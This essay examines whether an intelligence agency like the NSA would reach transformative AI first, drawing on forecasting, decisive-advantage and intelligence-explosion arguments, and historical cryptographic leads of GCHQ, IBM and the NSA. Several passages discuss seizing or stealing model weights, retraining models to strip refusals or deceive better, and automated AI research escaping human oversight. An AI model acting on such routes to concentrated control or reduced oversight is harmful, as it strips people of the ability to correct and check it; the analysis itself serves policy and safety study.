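# Would a state intelligence agency reach transformative AI first, and what would that mean for safety research?

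## The argument that an intelligence agency would be first

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about who will build it. Since at least 2011, some have suggested a state intelligence agency, usually the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Much of the research on AI safety, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend and on detecting when they do not, is done in universities, nonprofits and companies. If an agency builds transformative AI in secret, these researchers may never meet its builders or even learn that it exists, and their results may have little effect.

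Mitchell Porter made the case in *A singularity scenario* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members had debated the risks of advanced AI for some years. He was responding to a *Wired* article about a giant data center that the NSA was building in Utah to store and analyse the secret data it collects. The article was mainly about the constitutional problem of domestic eavesdropping, but Porter thought the data center could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. His post was partly the plot of a novel, in which devout Mormon computer scientists at the Utah site try to steer the agency's AI toward their own values. Readers downvoted it without commenting, so he put the serious part in a comment underneath.

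Porter compared two organisations. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to design a "friendly" AI, one with values that would be good for humanity. The NSA had a budget of billions, thousands of mathematicians with doctorates, and a mission that required it to stay ahead of everyone in codebreaking and data analysis and so, Porter thought, in theoretical computer science too. He had little doubt that the NSA was more likely to build the first AGI. Google, IBM, Russia's FSB or the owners of Japan's biggest supercomputer might conceivably get there first, but he put the NSA well ahead of them all. The institute believed that the values of the first AI would determine the future, so Porter concluded that what went on inside the NSA mattered far more than the institute's work. He thought outsiders could at most make correct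 observations that insiders might notice. One reader called the conclusion almost inescapable, with the single reservation that the agency might be too slow.

Porter did not lay this out as a proof. Spelled out, and pushed a little further than he pushed it, the argument runs:

1. Intelligence agencies have the strongest motive to build transformative AI.
2. They have more money and more talent than anyone else.
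3. Their secret work runs ahead of public work.
4. So an intelligence agency will build transformative AI first.
5. Whoever is first decides the outcome.
6. Outsiders cannot influence a secret project.
7. So safety research done outside the agencies is futile.

Porter did not go as far as the last line. His post ends by asking what readers would want to tell the people on the winning project before they take their final steps, which would be a pointless question if he thought nobody on the project could be listening.

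### What counts as an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency is a state body that collects secret information or conducts covert operations. The NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) are American examples. Britain has GCHQ, its signals intelligence service, and China has the Ministry of State Security. By contrast, armed forces exist to fight, and a civilian science body such as the US National Science Foundation funds research that scientists mostly publish. These categories can overlap. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and a serving general or admiral usually runs it.

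The distinction between a government and its intelligence agencies still matters, because the argument relies on advantages specific to the agencies, such as their codebreaking mathematicians and long experience of keeping technical work secret. If a crash programme run by the army or an energy ministry, with industrial contractors and money voted by a legislature, got there first, that would not make Porter right about the NSA. The early discussion constantly conflates "the government" with "the agencies", and much of the evidence it offers that an agency would be first only supports the broader claim that a government would be.

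### Two arguments in one list

The list contains a forecast about who wins and a verdict about what outsiders can do, and either can fail while the other stands.

Motive, money and a habit of being ahead don't show that any agency has started work on transformative AI, so someone could grant all three and still doubt that an agency will get there first. The reader who worried about slowness had identified this gap. Porter offered no evidence of an AGI programme in Utah or anywhere else; he inferred a likely winner from a budget and a mission. That inference has some merit, since the mission does demand advanced computer science, but an agency can be the best in the world at codebreaking without ever funding an attempt at general intelligence.

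Outside safety research could be futile even if a company, rather than the NSA, developed transformative AI first. If the company worked in secret and its staff ignored everything written outside it, outside researchers would have no more influence than they would over the NSA, and the first developer might still decide the outcome.

If the NSA gets there first, outside safety research keeps some of its value unless being first gives the agency decisive control over AI and its developers ignore outside work. If rivals are close behind and no single developer is in control, safety results can still improve the rivals' systems. If the agency does gain decisive control but its engineers read the published literature, outside research might be more valuable than ever, since the one project that matters would be using it. Secrecy stops a project from sharing its own results, but it is much less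 clear that it stops engineers from reading other people's papers.

### Why a state would want to be first

Writers had worked out the motive before Porter, mostly by comparison with the atomic bomb. They started from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems design better successors, which then design better ones still. Some authors wanted regulation to slow the field down. Enthusiasts replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and some of them pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Carl Shulman, 2009) discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

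Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought a state could start an "AI Manhattan Project" so that, for some months or perhaps years, it alone would have advanced AI systems. It would use those systems to speed up research so much that a rival only months behind could be many technological generations behind. A lead of that size, unlike a lead of one generation, might let the state safely disarm even a rival with nuclear weapons. Governments would therefore have strong incentives to push the research hard and to control any system capable of setting off an intelligence explosion. Shulman and Armstrong also warned in their abstract that the powers with the most cavalier attitude to accidents would be the most likely to take the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

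All of this depends on the intelligence explosion being fast, which was and is in dispute. Even if the explosion were fast, the argument supports the claim that a government would want to be first, but gives very little reason to think the NSA would be the part of government to do it. Nothing in the argument favors an intelligence agency over an army, and the project they borrowed the name from was an army project.

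The parts of this argument are only loosely connected, as *Singularity Rising* (2012), by the economist James Miller, shows. Miller argued that the first country to build an obedient superhuman AI would gain control of everything, including the power to shut down its rivals' projects. He thought rivals who understood the danger might race anyway because they were in a prisoner's dilemma (a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated). In one of his scenarios, a US president has ordered the CIA to penetrate the Chinese AI programme but has little hope of success, because the whole programme consists of twenty software engineers. The CIA's only role in this scenario is spying, and it has no part in building AI. If twenty engineers can do the job, a budget of billions buys much less of a lead than Porter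 assumed.

### Would an agency notice, and would anyone listen?

The earliest exchange about the NSA followed a June 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute. In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take that team from tiny to ruling the world within weeks.

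In the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter offered the NSA as a counterexample of sorts: proof that a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay ahead if it is big and rich enough, where otherwise open collaboration tends to win. Another pointed out that Hanson's case was about small teams and did not touch nation-states, which start with a large share of the world's research and can keep secrets, as they did with nuclear weapons. Hanson had a separate answer to that, as this commenter reported it, namely that governments are too stupid to notice such a technology before it turns the world upside down. The NSA's advocate was incredulous. Even the NSA, even IARPA, whose job it is? (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research on behalf of the US agencies.)

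When pressed, the same commenter took a more careful position, saying that the specialists would understand but that it was uncertain whether senior officials would take them seriously and whether head office would approve. This weakens the premise about motive. An agency has the relevant motive only if the people who control its budget believe that transformative AI is possible and near, and in 2011 very few senior people anywhere believed that.

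In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom took seriously the possibility that officials would fail to see an AI breakthrough coming. He noted that bureaucracies can be clumsy and rigid. Officials might treat the subject as taboo because of religious or political controversy or its association with cranks, and industry might lobby to protect profitable lines of business. Political leaders might also ignore an agency that got it right. Bostrom again used the example of the atomic bomb. Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even after the project had reached full scale. Bostrom concluded that nobody could rule out a total intelligence failure, especially if the breakthrough came before the issue rose to public prominence. The objection is weaker now that the issue is prominent.

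He also concluded from it that activists might plan mainly for cases where states have not yet recognised AI's importance, since small groups have the most influence there, even if activists think it more likely that states will end up in control. This is one of the replies to the charge of futility.

The commenter who championed the NSA in 2011 said the public didn't know about its secret projects because it was so good at keeping secrets. Bostrom wrote that agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, but added in a note that agencies that were looking hard might not show it. Both remarks are fair, but if an agency that is far ahead and an agency that has nothing would look the same from outside, an agency's silence is not evidence either way. The case that an agency would be first has to rest on things people can check, such as budgets, staff and declassified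 records of past secret work.

### Building it or taking it

Bostrom distinguishes the size of the group that engineers the system from the size of the group that controls whether, when and how anyone builds it. The argument about the NSA blurs this distinction. Scientists and engineers made the atomic bomb, but the US military controlled them and the government directed the military. Similarly, a company's engineers could be first to build transformative AI while a state decides what happens to it.

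Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that they believed was close to an intelligence explosion. A powerful state might also go after foreign projects through espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy what it could not acquire. In his account, intelligence agencies mainly watch for such projects. They would start monitoring the people working on superintelligence once prestigious scientists came to believe it might be just around the corner, and the state could step in when a project showed enough progress. Bostrom thought such monitoring was easier when a project needs a lot of physical capital and harder for AI, which in 2014 he could describe as needing only a personal computer. Training a leading model now takes a data center, so by his reasoning monitoring has become easier.

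A state that can take a system has less need to build it first, and the premise that the first developer decides the outcome also looks weaker. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) granted that the United States might have dominated the world with its early monopoly on the atomic bomb, but added that any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued there that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. An intelligence agency is in a similar position relative to its government.

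Some private projects would be hard to seize. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* lists exceptions such as a sudden jump in capability before anyone realizes what is coming, and developers who stay underground long enough or move to a country where nobody can seize their work. The essay still predicts that governments will dominate in the long run, and it cites OpenAI head Sam Altman's view that governments would probably out-resource any private company if they got serious.

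Since 2012, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have come to train the leading models, and intelligence agencies are among their customers. Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called Bostrom's passage on monitoring and nationalization politically naive, partly because it assumed that technology firms were not already bound up with the national security state. His short post gives little argument for this, but it does identify an assumption that Porter and Bostrom shared, that the state and the firms were clearly separate.

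More recent writing tends to frame the question in terms of control. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* considers a world in which the United States and China, whether racing or cooperating, keep everyone else from getting comparable systems. Fewer people could then misuse AGI or lose control of it, but a malignant actor who seized one of the few systems might be impossible to dislodge.

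## What being first means and whether it decides the outcome

A claim that the NSA will "have transformative AI first" could mean at least five things, which would give the agency very different amounts of power. The agency might build the system with its own staff. It might command a company's engineers while they build it. It might buy a finished copy or obtain one by legal right. It might steal a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. Or it might just see the system before the public does.

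| What the agency does | Who decides on training | Who decides on safety measures | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the system | The agency | The agency | The agency and its political superiors |
| Commands the builders | The agency starts and stops it; the company's engineers run it | The agency can set requirements; the engineers work out the rest | The agency, and perhaps the company for its own copy |
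| Acquires a finished copy | The company | The company, until the agency retrains its copy | The agency for its copy, within any contract or law |
| Steals a copy | The company | The company, until the thief retrains its copy | The thief for its copy; the company for the original |
| Sees the system early | The company | The company, perhaps after advice from the agency | The company |

A company under state command still makes many of the technical decisions. An official can order a training run to start or stop without understanding it, but the company's engineers choose the data, decide which behaviour to reward and interpret the test results.

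What an agency can do with a system depends on the kind of access it has. An agency that buys the weights can run the model on its own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards. One that steals the weights can do the same, with no contract to restrain it. If an agency buys only an account on the company's servers, the company can change the model or cut the agency off. An agency that only sees the system early gets some time, perhaps enough to warn its government and patch its networks, but no control over the system.

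### A strict definition and three cases

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked eleven forecasters and policy experts whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first very powerful AI system. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), the resulting report, defines a project as government-led if the government both decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and acquires the final model, so that it decides how or whether to deploy it.

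AIR-10 is a hypothetical AI system that would make leading AI research teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and architectures. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 and other teams one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system.

Under this definition, the government must be able to deploy its own copy of the system as it sees fit, but it need not choose the datasets, and a contractor may keep a copy too. "Government" covers Congress, the president and any federal agency. The organisers asked separately whether the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control such a project, but they grouped the two together, so even a confident answer wouldn't show whether Porter was right about the NSA in particular.

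Suppose the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and can force the company to stop. The president never intervenes, and the company trains and deploys its system. The organisers say this doesn't count as a government-led project, because the government never acquires the model. They don't object that the president never used the power to stop the run, so they seem to regard having that power as enough.

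In the second case, the government plays no part in training, but a law requires any company whose model has certain militarily important abilities to hand over a copy. This doesn't count either, since the government acquires the model without having decided on its development. The organisers add that a combination of the two cases could count. That is slightly odd, because a president with an unused power to stop training and a legal right to a copy could be leading the project on paper while the company's employees made every decision about how the system behaves.

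The organisers did not discuss an agency that buys a model and retrains it, but under their definitions the answer depends on when the system becomes an AIR-10. They treat a project as running from the start of the training run, through any later enhancements, until the system reaches that level. If the company's model had already reached it, the project ended before the sale and the agency is just a customer. If the agency's retraining brings a weaker model to that level, the case resembles what the organisers call nationalization, in which a project begins in a private lab and finishes in a government one. They allow that the handover may consist only of the weights of a system still in development. But a model on sale isn't obviously still in development, and the organisers also say to judge a system by its most critical component, which here is probably the large general-purpose model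 that the company built. So the agency's retraining probably meets the definition if it is long and produces the crucial ability, but probably not if it is light.

For safety, it matters little whether a system was already an AIR-10 when the agency bought it, because retraining can remove its refusals or make it better at deceiving people either way. Three workshop participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had created it, and one thought the Pentagon was more likely to control a later version adapted for military use than the first AIR-10. If they are right, the project that builds the first AIR-10 won't be government-led, but a military or intelligence agency may still decide how its own version behaves.

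### How a short lead could become decisive

Porter's conclusion follows only if an agency gets there first in one of these senses and whoever is first decides the outcome. To decide the outcome, the leader would need what writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. A company that is a few months ahead of its competitors today does not have such a lead.

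The argument that this could change relies on AI speeding up AI research. Shulman and Armstrong made it in 2011, when no AI system did significant research. It now has more prominent support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) was co-written by the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues observe that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but once AI systems can do the work, developers can run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more, which then help to build better AI researchers. They think this could compress years of progress into months or less, and could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

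Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many tests. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month gap amounts to roughly 8 points.

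Suppose the leader reaches the level at which AI triples its speed of progress, and the follower takes another seven months to reach that level at the old speed. By then the leader is about 25 points ahead, three times the original gap. By comparison, OpenAI's models gained about 16 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. With a tenfold speed-up the gap would be about 80 points, although it is unclear what such a large difference on the index would mean.

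Tripling is not an extreme assumption among people who model this. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave a 60% chance that an explosion driven by better software alone would compress more than three years of progress into one. Their figure comes from a growth model, though, which assumes that AI can fully automate AI research, and that has not happened yet.

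In this example the follower is still only seven months behind on the calendar, so if the leader's progress levels off, the follower catches up seven months later. A leader who wants a permanent advantage therefore has to use the temporary one for something irreversible, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data centers, before the rival catches up, steals the system or attacks first. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Premise 5 is thus less reassuring for an agency that hopes to benefit from it, because a rival that believes the premise has every reason to act before the agency finishes.

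It is also somewhat unclear who the "whoever" in the premise would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in September 2026 that if humans managed to control superintelligent AI, it would obey "a tiny handful of people" (CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Those people might be a company's executives, an agency's leaders or a president's staff. A state could gain a decisive advantage over other states while people within its own borders fought for control of the system. Chan and colleagues expect such an advantage to weaken checks and balances between branches of government as well as between countries.

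### Whether AI research has started to run away

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims, cited by Chan and colleagues, are self-reported. Automating a quarter of the tasks might not speed up research much if people still have to do the rest or if everyone is waiting for chips.

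The most careful attempt to turn such reports into an answer is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). They ask when the acceleration of AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems could keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labor, training chips or other outside inputs. Full automation of research would not guarantee this, because ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances.

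Their condition is a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic improvement) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. The extra effort is the proportional gain in research productivity when models improve by one point on Epoch's index. The last number comes from Epoch's estimates, which imply that models gain about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

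Cunningham and colleagues find that the acceleration sustains itself if one more point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. This roughly matches the formula with a return to research near 1, since 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. At that rate, each point leads to better algorithms that add another point. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared. At 9%, each point adds only about 0.6 of a point, that gain adds about a third of a point, and the effect dies away. Progress continues, but it needs a growing supply of researchers and chips.

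So the answer as of September 2026 was "not yet", though this was quite uncertain. The 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's documentation for one model gives roughly 4 times, and Cunningham and colleagues say such numbers are hard to interpret. Companies also publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending between people and computing. The estimate has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the threshold will be crossed soon. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop but do not yet identify how much an improvement in AI research ability speeds up later development.

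Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts on mathematical grounds the most extreme scenario, in which growth shoots up towards infinity at a finite date. This can happen only if the time each cycle takes, from better AI to better research to the next AI, quickly shrinks towards zero. It can't happen if each new system needs even a few weeks of training, however much each one improves on the last. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever shooting up in this way. A decisive strategic advantage doesn't require infinite growth, and a burst of rapid growth lasting a year might be enough.

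Those who warn of an explosion accept several of these limits. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that they consider an explosion far from certain, and that shortages of computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish AI's ability to improve AI from its broader abilities, which might improve much less. This matters for premise 5 because a decisive advantage over other states would take broad abilities, for instance in military planning, engineering and manufacturing. Some of these depend on factories, which don't speed up just because an algorithm does. A leader could therefore be far ahead in AI research and still lack the means to impose its will on others.

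Forecasts became more dramatic in the autumn. On 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the military news outlet *Defense One*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. An early arrival would leave a government little time to start its own project, but it wouldn't determine how long the first developer stayed ahead.

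### Short leads and spreading capabilities

Recent history gives premise 5 little support. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and no model since has come close, with OpenAI's o1 leading for just over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and Epoch's count in 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. These figures are for individual models, so a company may keep the lead when its new model overtakes its old one.

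Capabilities also spread to people who could never train a leading model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that, on several tests, the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. That suggests a developer has to keep improving its models to keep an advantage.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that it is dangerous and misguided to see AGI as a "wonder weapon" that delivers a decisive strategic advantage just by existing. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so they think the country that applies it most effectively across its whole economy will gain most, and that an attempt to keep the knowledge from others will probably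 fail. This is a sensible account of how technologies have spread in the past. It is a weaker answer to the argument about acceleration, because a state that alone had several years' worth of extra progress might not need to wait for its small businesses to adopt AGI.

All this evidence about leads comes from a period when, if Cunningham and colleagues are right, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, so it can't show how leads would behave afterwards. It does help in estimating how big the lead would probably be at the start, which matters a lot. In the earlier example, the leader is only seven weeks ahead of the next American company. If the pace of progress triples, the gap grows from about 2 points to a little under 6, or roughly five months of progress at the recent pace. That would be a strong commercial position, but far from world domination. Several American companies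 would probably reach the acceleration within weeks of one another, well before a Chinese developer, unless the acceleration were much greater than a tripling.

An agency project might not follow this pattern. Outsiders can only score models they can test, so a secret system would be missing from Epoch's index, and an agency would not publish its weights. A government, unlike a company, can also order its domestic rivals to stop. If it did, the relevant lead would be over foreign states, and that lead has been months rather than weeks.

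Premise 5 therefore holds only under certain conditions. If progress continues at something like its recent pace, being first won't give anyone control for long. If progress accelerates strongly while one developer is well ahead, and that developer's advantage extends beyond AI research to physical power, being first might decide a great deal. Nobody can say with much confidence which to expect. According to Clark's summary of its paper in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND similarly concluded that too little is known about the path to superintelligence to pick a single plan, so the United States should spend money now to keep its options open.

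### When a system's behaviour is settled

For safety research, being "first" means being in charge when people make the decisions that determine how the system behaves. Engineers make many of these decisions when they choose what to train the system on and what to reward. Managers make others when they decide which test results are bad enough to justify stopping. Anyone who later retrains the system makes some of these decisions again.

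An agency that sees a system a month early has no part in making it safe. An agency that buys a copy and doesn't change it gets whatever safety the company built in, along with any outside research the company used. Once the agency retrains that copy, its own engineers need to know how to keep the model safe, and it no longer matters much that the agency came second. An agency that can legally stop a training run but has nobody who understands the test results may qualify as the project's leader and still have very little influence on the outcome.

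An intelligence explosion would bring the important decisions forward. Chan and colleagues fear that people may have little or no oversight of automated AI research. If so, a fault in the system that starts the process could carry over into its successors, and the best chance to catch it would be before AI takes over the research. The people who choose that system, test it and decide how closely to supervise it would then have more influence on safety than whoever acquires a successor six months later, even if that is an intelligence agency acquiring the first transformative AI.

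## How far ahead secret agencies have been in cryptography

Premise 3, that agencies' secret work runs ahead of public work, is easiest to test in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, because agencies have worked on it for a century and some of their old secrets have come out. The boldest claims also come from cryptography. In an online debate about secret government AI projects, someone who had worked in the field wrote that people there generally considered the NSA to be 20 to 30 years ahead of public research. In another debate, sceptics offered to bet at 15 to 1 against a 30-year lead. They found a broad lead of three years plausible, or perhaps ten in a neglected specialty.

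### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to agree on a secret key beforehand, perhaps by courier. James Ellis of GCHQ thought this step might be avoidable. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) recounts that Ellis got the idea from an unknown researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested during the Second World War that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver knew what the noise was and could subtract it. The receiver therefore did part of the encrypting, using a secret that the caller never had to learn.

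Ellis wrote a report in January 1970 on the possibility of public-key encryption. His GCHQ colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical method on 20 November 1973, according to a textbook's reference list. In Cocks's method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting it requires the primes, and nobody has published a fast way to find them from the product on an ordinary computer. A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, wrote related reports in 1974 and 1976, according to an O'Reilly textbook.

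Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method as Cocks's, now called RSA after their initials. So GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and a little under four on the method. It kept its work secret until December 1997. Diffie had reason to dispute GCHQ's claim, but he accepted that it had made the discovery in parallel, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education.

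This case is also relevant to the claim that outside research is futile. *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010) describes a conference panel at which Hellman recalled his colleagues trying to discourage him. They told him that he would discover nothing new because the NSA had a massive budget and a head start of decades, and that the agency would classify anything he did discover. They were right that a secret agency could get there first, although the agency was Britain's GCHQ. But GCHQ kept its discovery secret, while the published version became the basis of most security protocols in regular use on the internet, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* acknowledges.

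It is unclear whether the NSA had public-key cryptography too. Shamir told the same panel that he had searched hundreds of article titles from the agency's technical journals and found no significant research on it. Brian Snow, a retired technical director at the NSA, replied that people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same terms.

### Differential cryptanalysis and DES

The longest documented lead concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 with advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles each block of a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of the secret key and then uses lookup tables called S-boxes to replace groups of bits with other bits.

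In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The machine mixes the same key bits into both messages in a pair, so the key cancels out of the difference that enters the S-boxes. Some starting differences lead to particular final differences more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key.

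Coppersmith disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that he and his colleagues at IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it, so an attacker needs more than a quadrillion bytes of chosen text to break DES this way. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Some of the ideas became public in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir then used it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* to break versions of DES with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key.

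That is a lead of about sixteen years, but IBM held it as much as the NSA did. Coppersmith doesn't say who discovered the attack first, but his colleagues had their own name for it, the "T attack", and he describes the knowledge as the team's. The case is good evidence that secret work can be far ahead of public work. For Porter's argument to hold today, though, an agency must be able to get ahead of a leading company, and the case is poor evidence of that.

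The NSA's influence on DES also weakened it in one respect. According to an internal NSA history quoted in an encyclopedia article in the offline library SolarSPELL, the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes but tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Losing eight bits made the key 256 times easier to find by trying every possibility.

Outsiders noticed this weakness before DES became a standard. In the cr.yp.to blog's *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recounts how Diffie and Hellman circulated a paper describing a $20 million machine that could break each key for about $5,000. The NSA replied that a search Diffie and Hellman expected to take one day would take about 91 years. The critics understood the mathematics, so if DES with a short key was useful to the agency, it was because the agency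 could influence the standard and build expensive machines.

### SHA-0 and Flame

The other two cases concern hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers only the fingerprint. Someone who can produce a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, can therefore get a harmless file signed and attach the signature to a malicious one.

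In 1993 the US government published a hash function designed by the NSA, now known as SHA-0. The NSA soon had it withdrawn, citing a flaw that it would not describe, and a corrected version called SHA-1 replaced it in 1995. The only change was to shift some bits by one position at an early stage. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack that finds collisions in SHA-0 in about 2^61 steps, roughly half a million times fewer than the 2^80 that its design should require. The attack did not work on SHA-1.

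So the NSA was at least three years ahead on this flaw. But it had also introduced the flaw, or at least missed it before publication, which is hard to reconcile with a lead of decades. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang also published a theoretical attack on SHA-1.

In May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a sophisticated spyware program, in the Middle East. Most observers assumed that a state had written it, though no state admitted to it. Flame infected Windows computers by posing as an official Microsoft update, with a signature forged using a collision in MD5, an older hash function. Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had made such an attack public in June 2009 and at first assumed that Flame's developers had copied it. But they had used an unpublished variant, and Stevens thought that designing it had required world-class cryptanalysis.

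It is unclear how far ahead this put Flame's developers. According to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*, Stevens thought it reasonable to assume that they had been developing their variant before June 2009. In that case, they may have led the academics or merely kept pace with them. They also may not have had better mathematics. The slides of *analyzing the md5 collision in flame* raise the question of whether they had a much faster algorithm or just a larger cluster of computers.

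| Secret result | Who had it | Known in secret by | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Method now called RSA | GCHQ | 1973 | 1977 | Just under 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | NSA | 1995 at the latest | 1998 | At least 3 years |
| Flame's collision method | Probably a state | Unknown | 2012; a different method by 2009 | Unknown |

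None of these gaps reaches 20 years. The larger figure may come from measuring to the date when the secret came out instead of the date when outsiders made the same discovery. GCHQ took 27 years to admit to Ellis's idea, but the public already had it for the last 21 of them. Coppersmith's paper appeared 20 years after IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, which had been public for the last four of those years.

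Snow's estimate was much lower. He told the panel in 2010 that the NSA was still ahead by "a small handful of years, on average". He conceded that it had been losing ground to universities and companies for 20 years, according to IT World Canada's *Former NSA tech chief*. His low estimate is notable because a retired official has some reason to flatter his old employer.

### Cases that count against a lead

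DES resists linear cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders found later, less well than one might expect if the NSA had been decades ahead when it advised IBM. The attack uses simple equations that link bits of the message, the coded text and the key, and that hold slightly more or less often than half the time. Over enough messages, this small bias reveals key bits. *Linear Cryptanalysis Method for DES Cipher* (Matsui, 1994) introduced the attack. A presentation from Mitsubishi Electric (2018) describes how the attack broke full DES in 1993, using twelve computers for 50 days and 2^43 (about nine trillion) known messages.

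The designers' ordering of the S-boxes is among the worst 9 to 16 percent for resisting linear cryptanalysis, according to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. Schneier concluded that the designers either did not know about this attack or knew about something even more powerful and guarded against that. Coppersmith recalled that IBM's criteria included a condition that helped against linear cryptanalysis, but not the stronger condition that would have worked best.

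A third possibility is that the NSA knew about the attack and didn't tell IBM. An agency that wanted a shorter key might also have been willing to leave another weakness in place. This seems a little far-fetched, because the attack needs nine trillion messages, which are extremely hard to collect, and trying every key was easier. Still, the case is better evidence of what IBM knew than of what the NSA knew.

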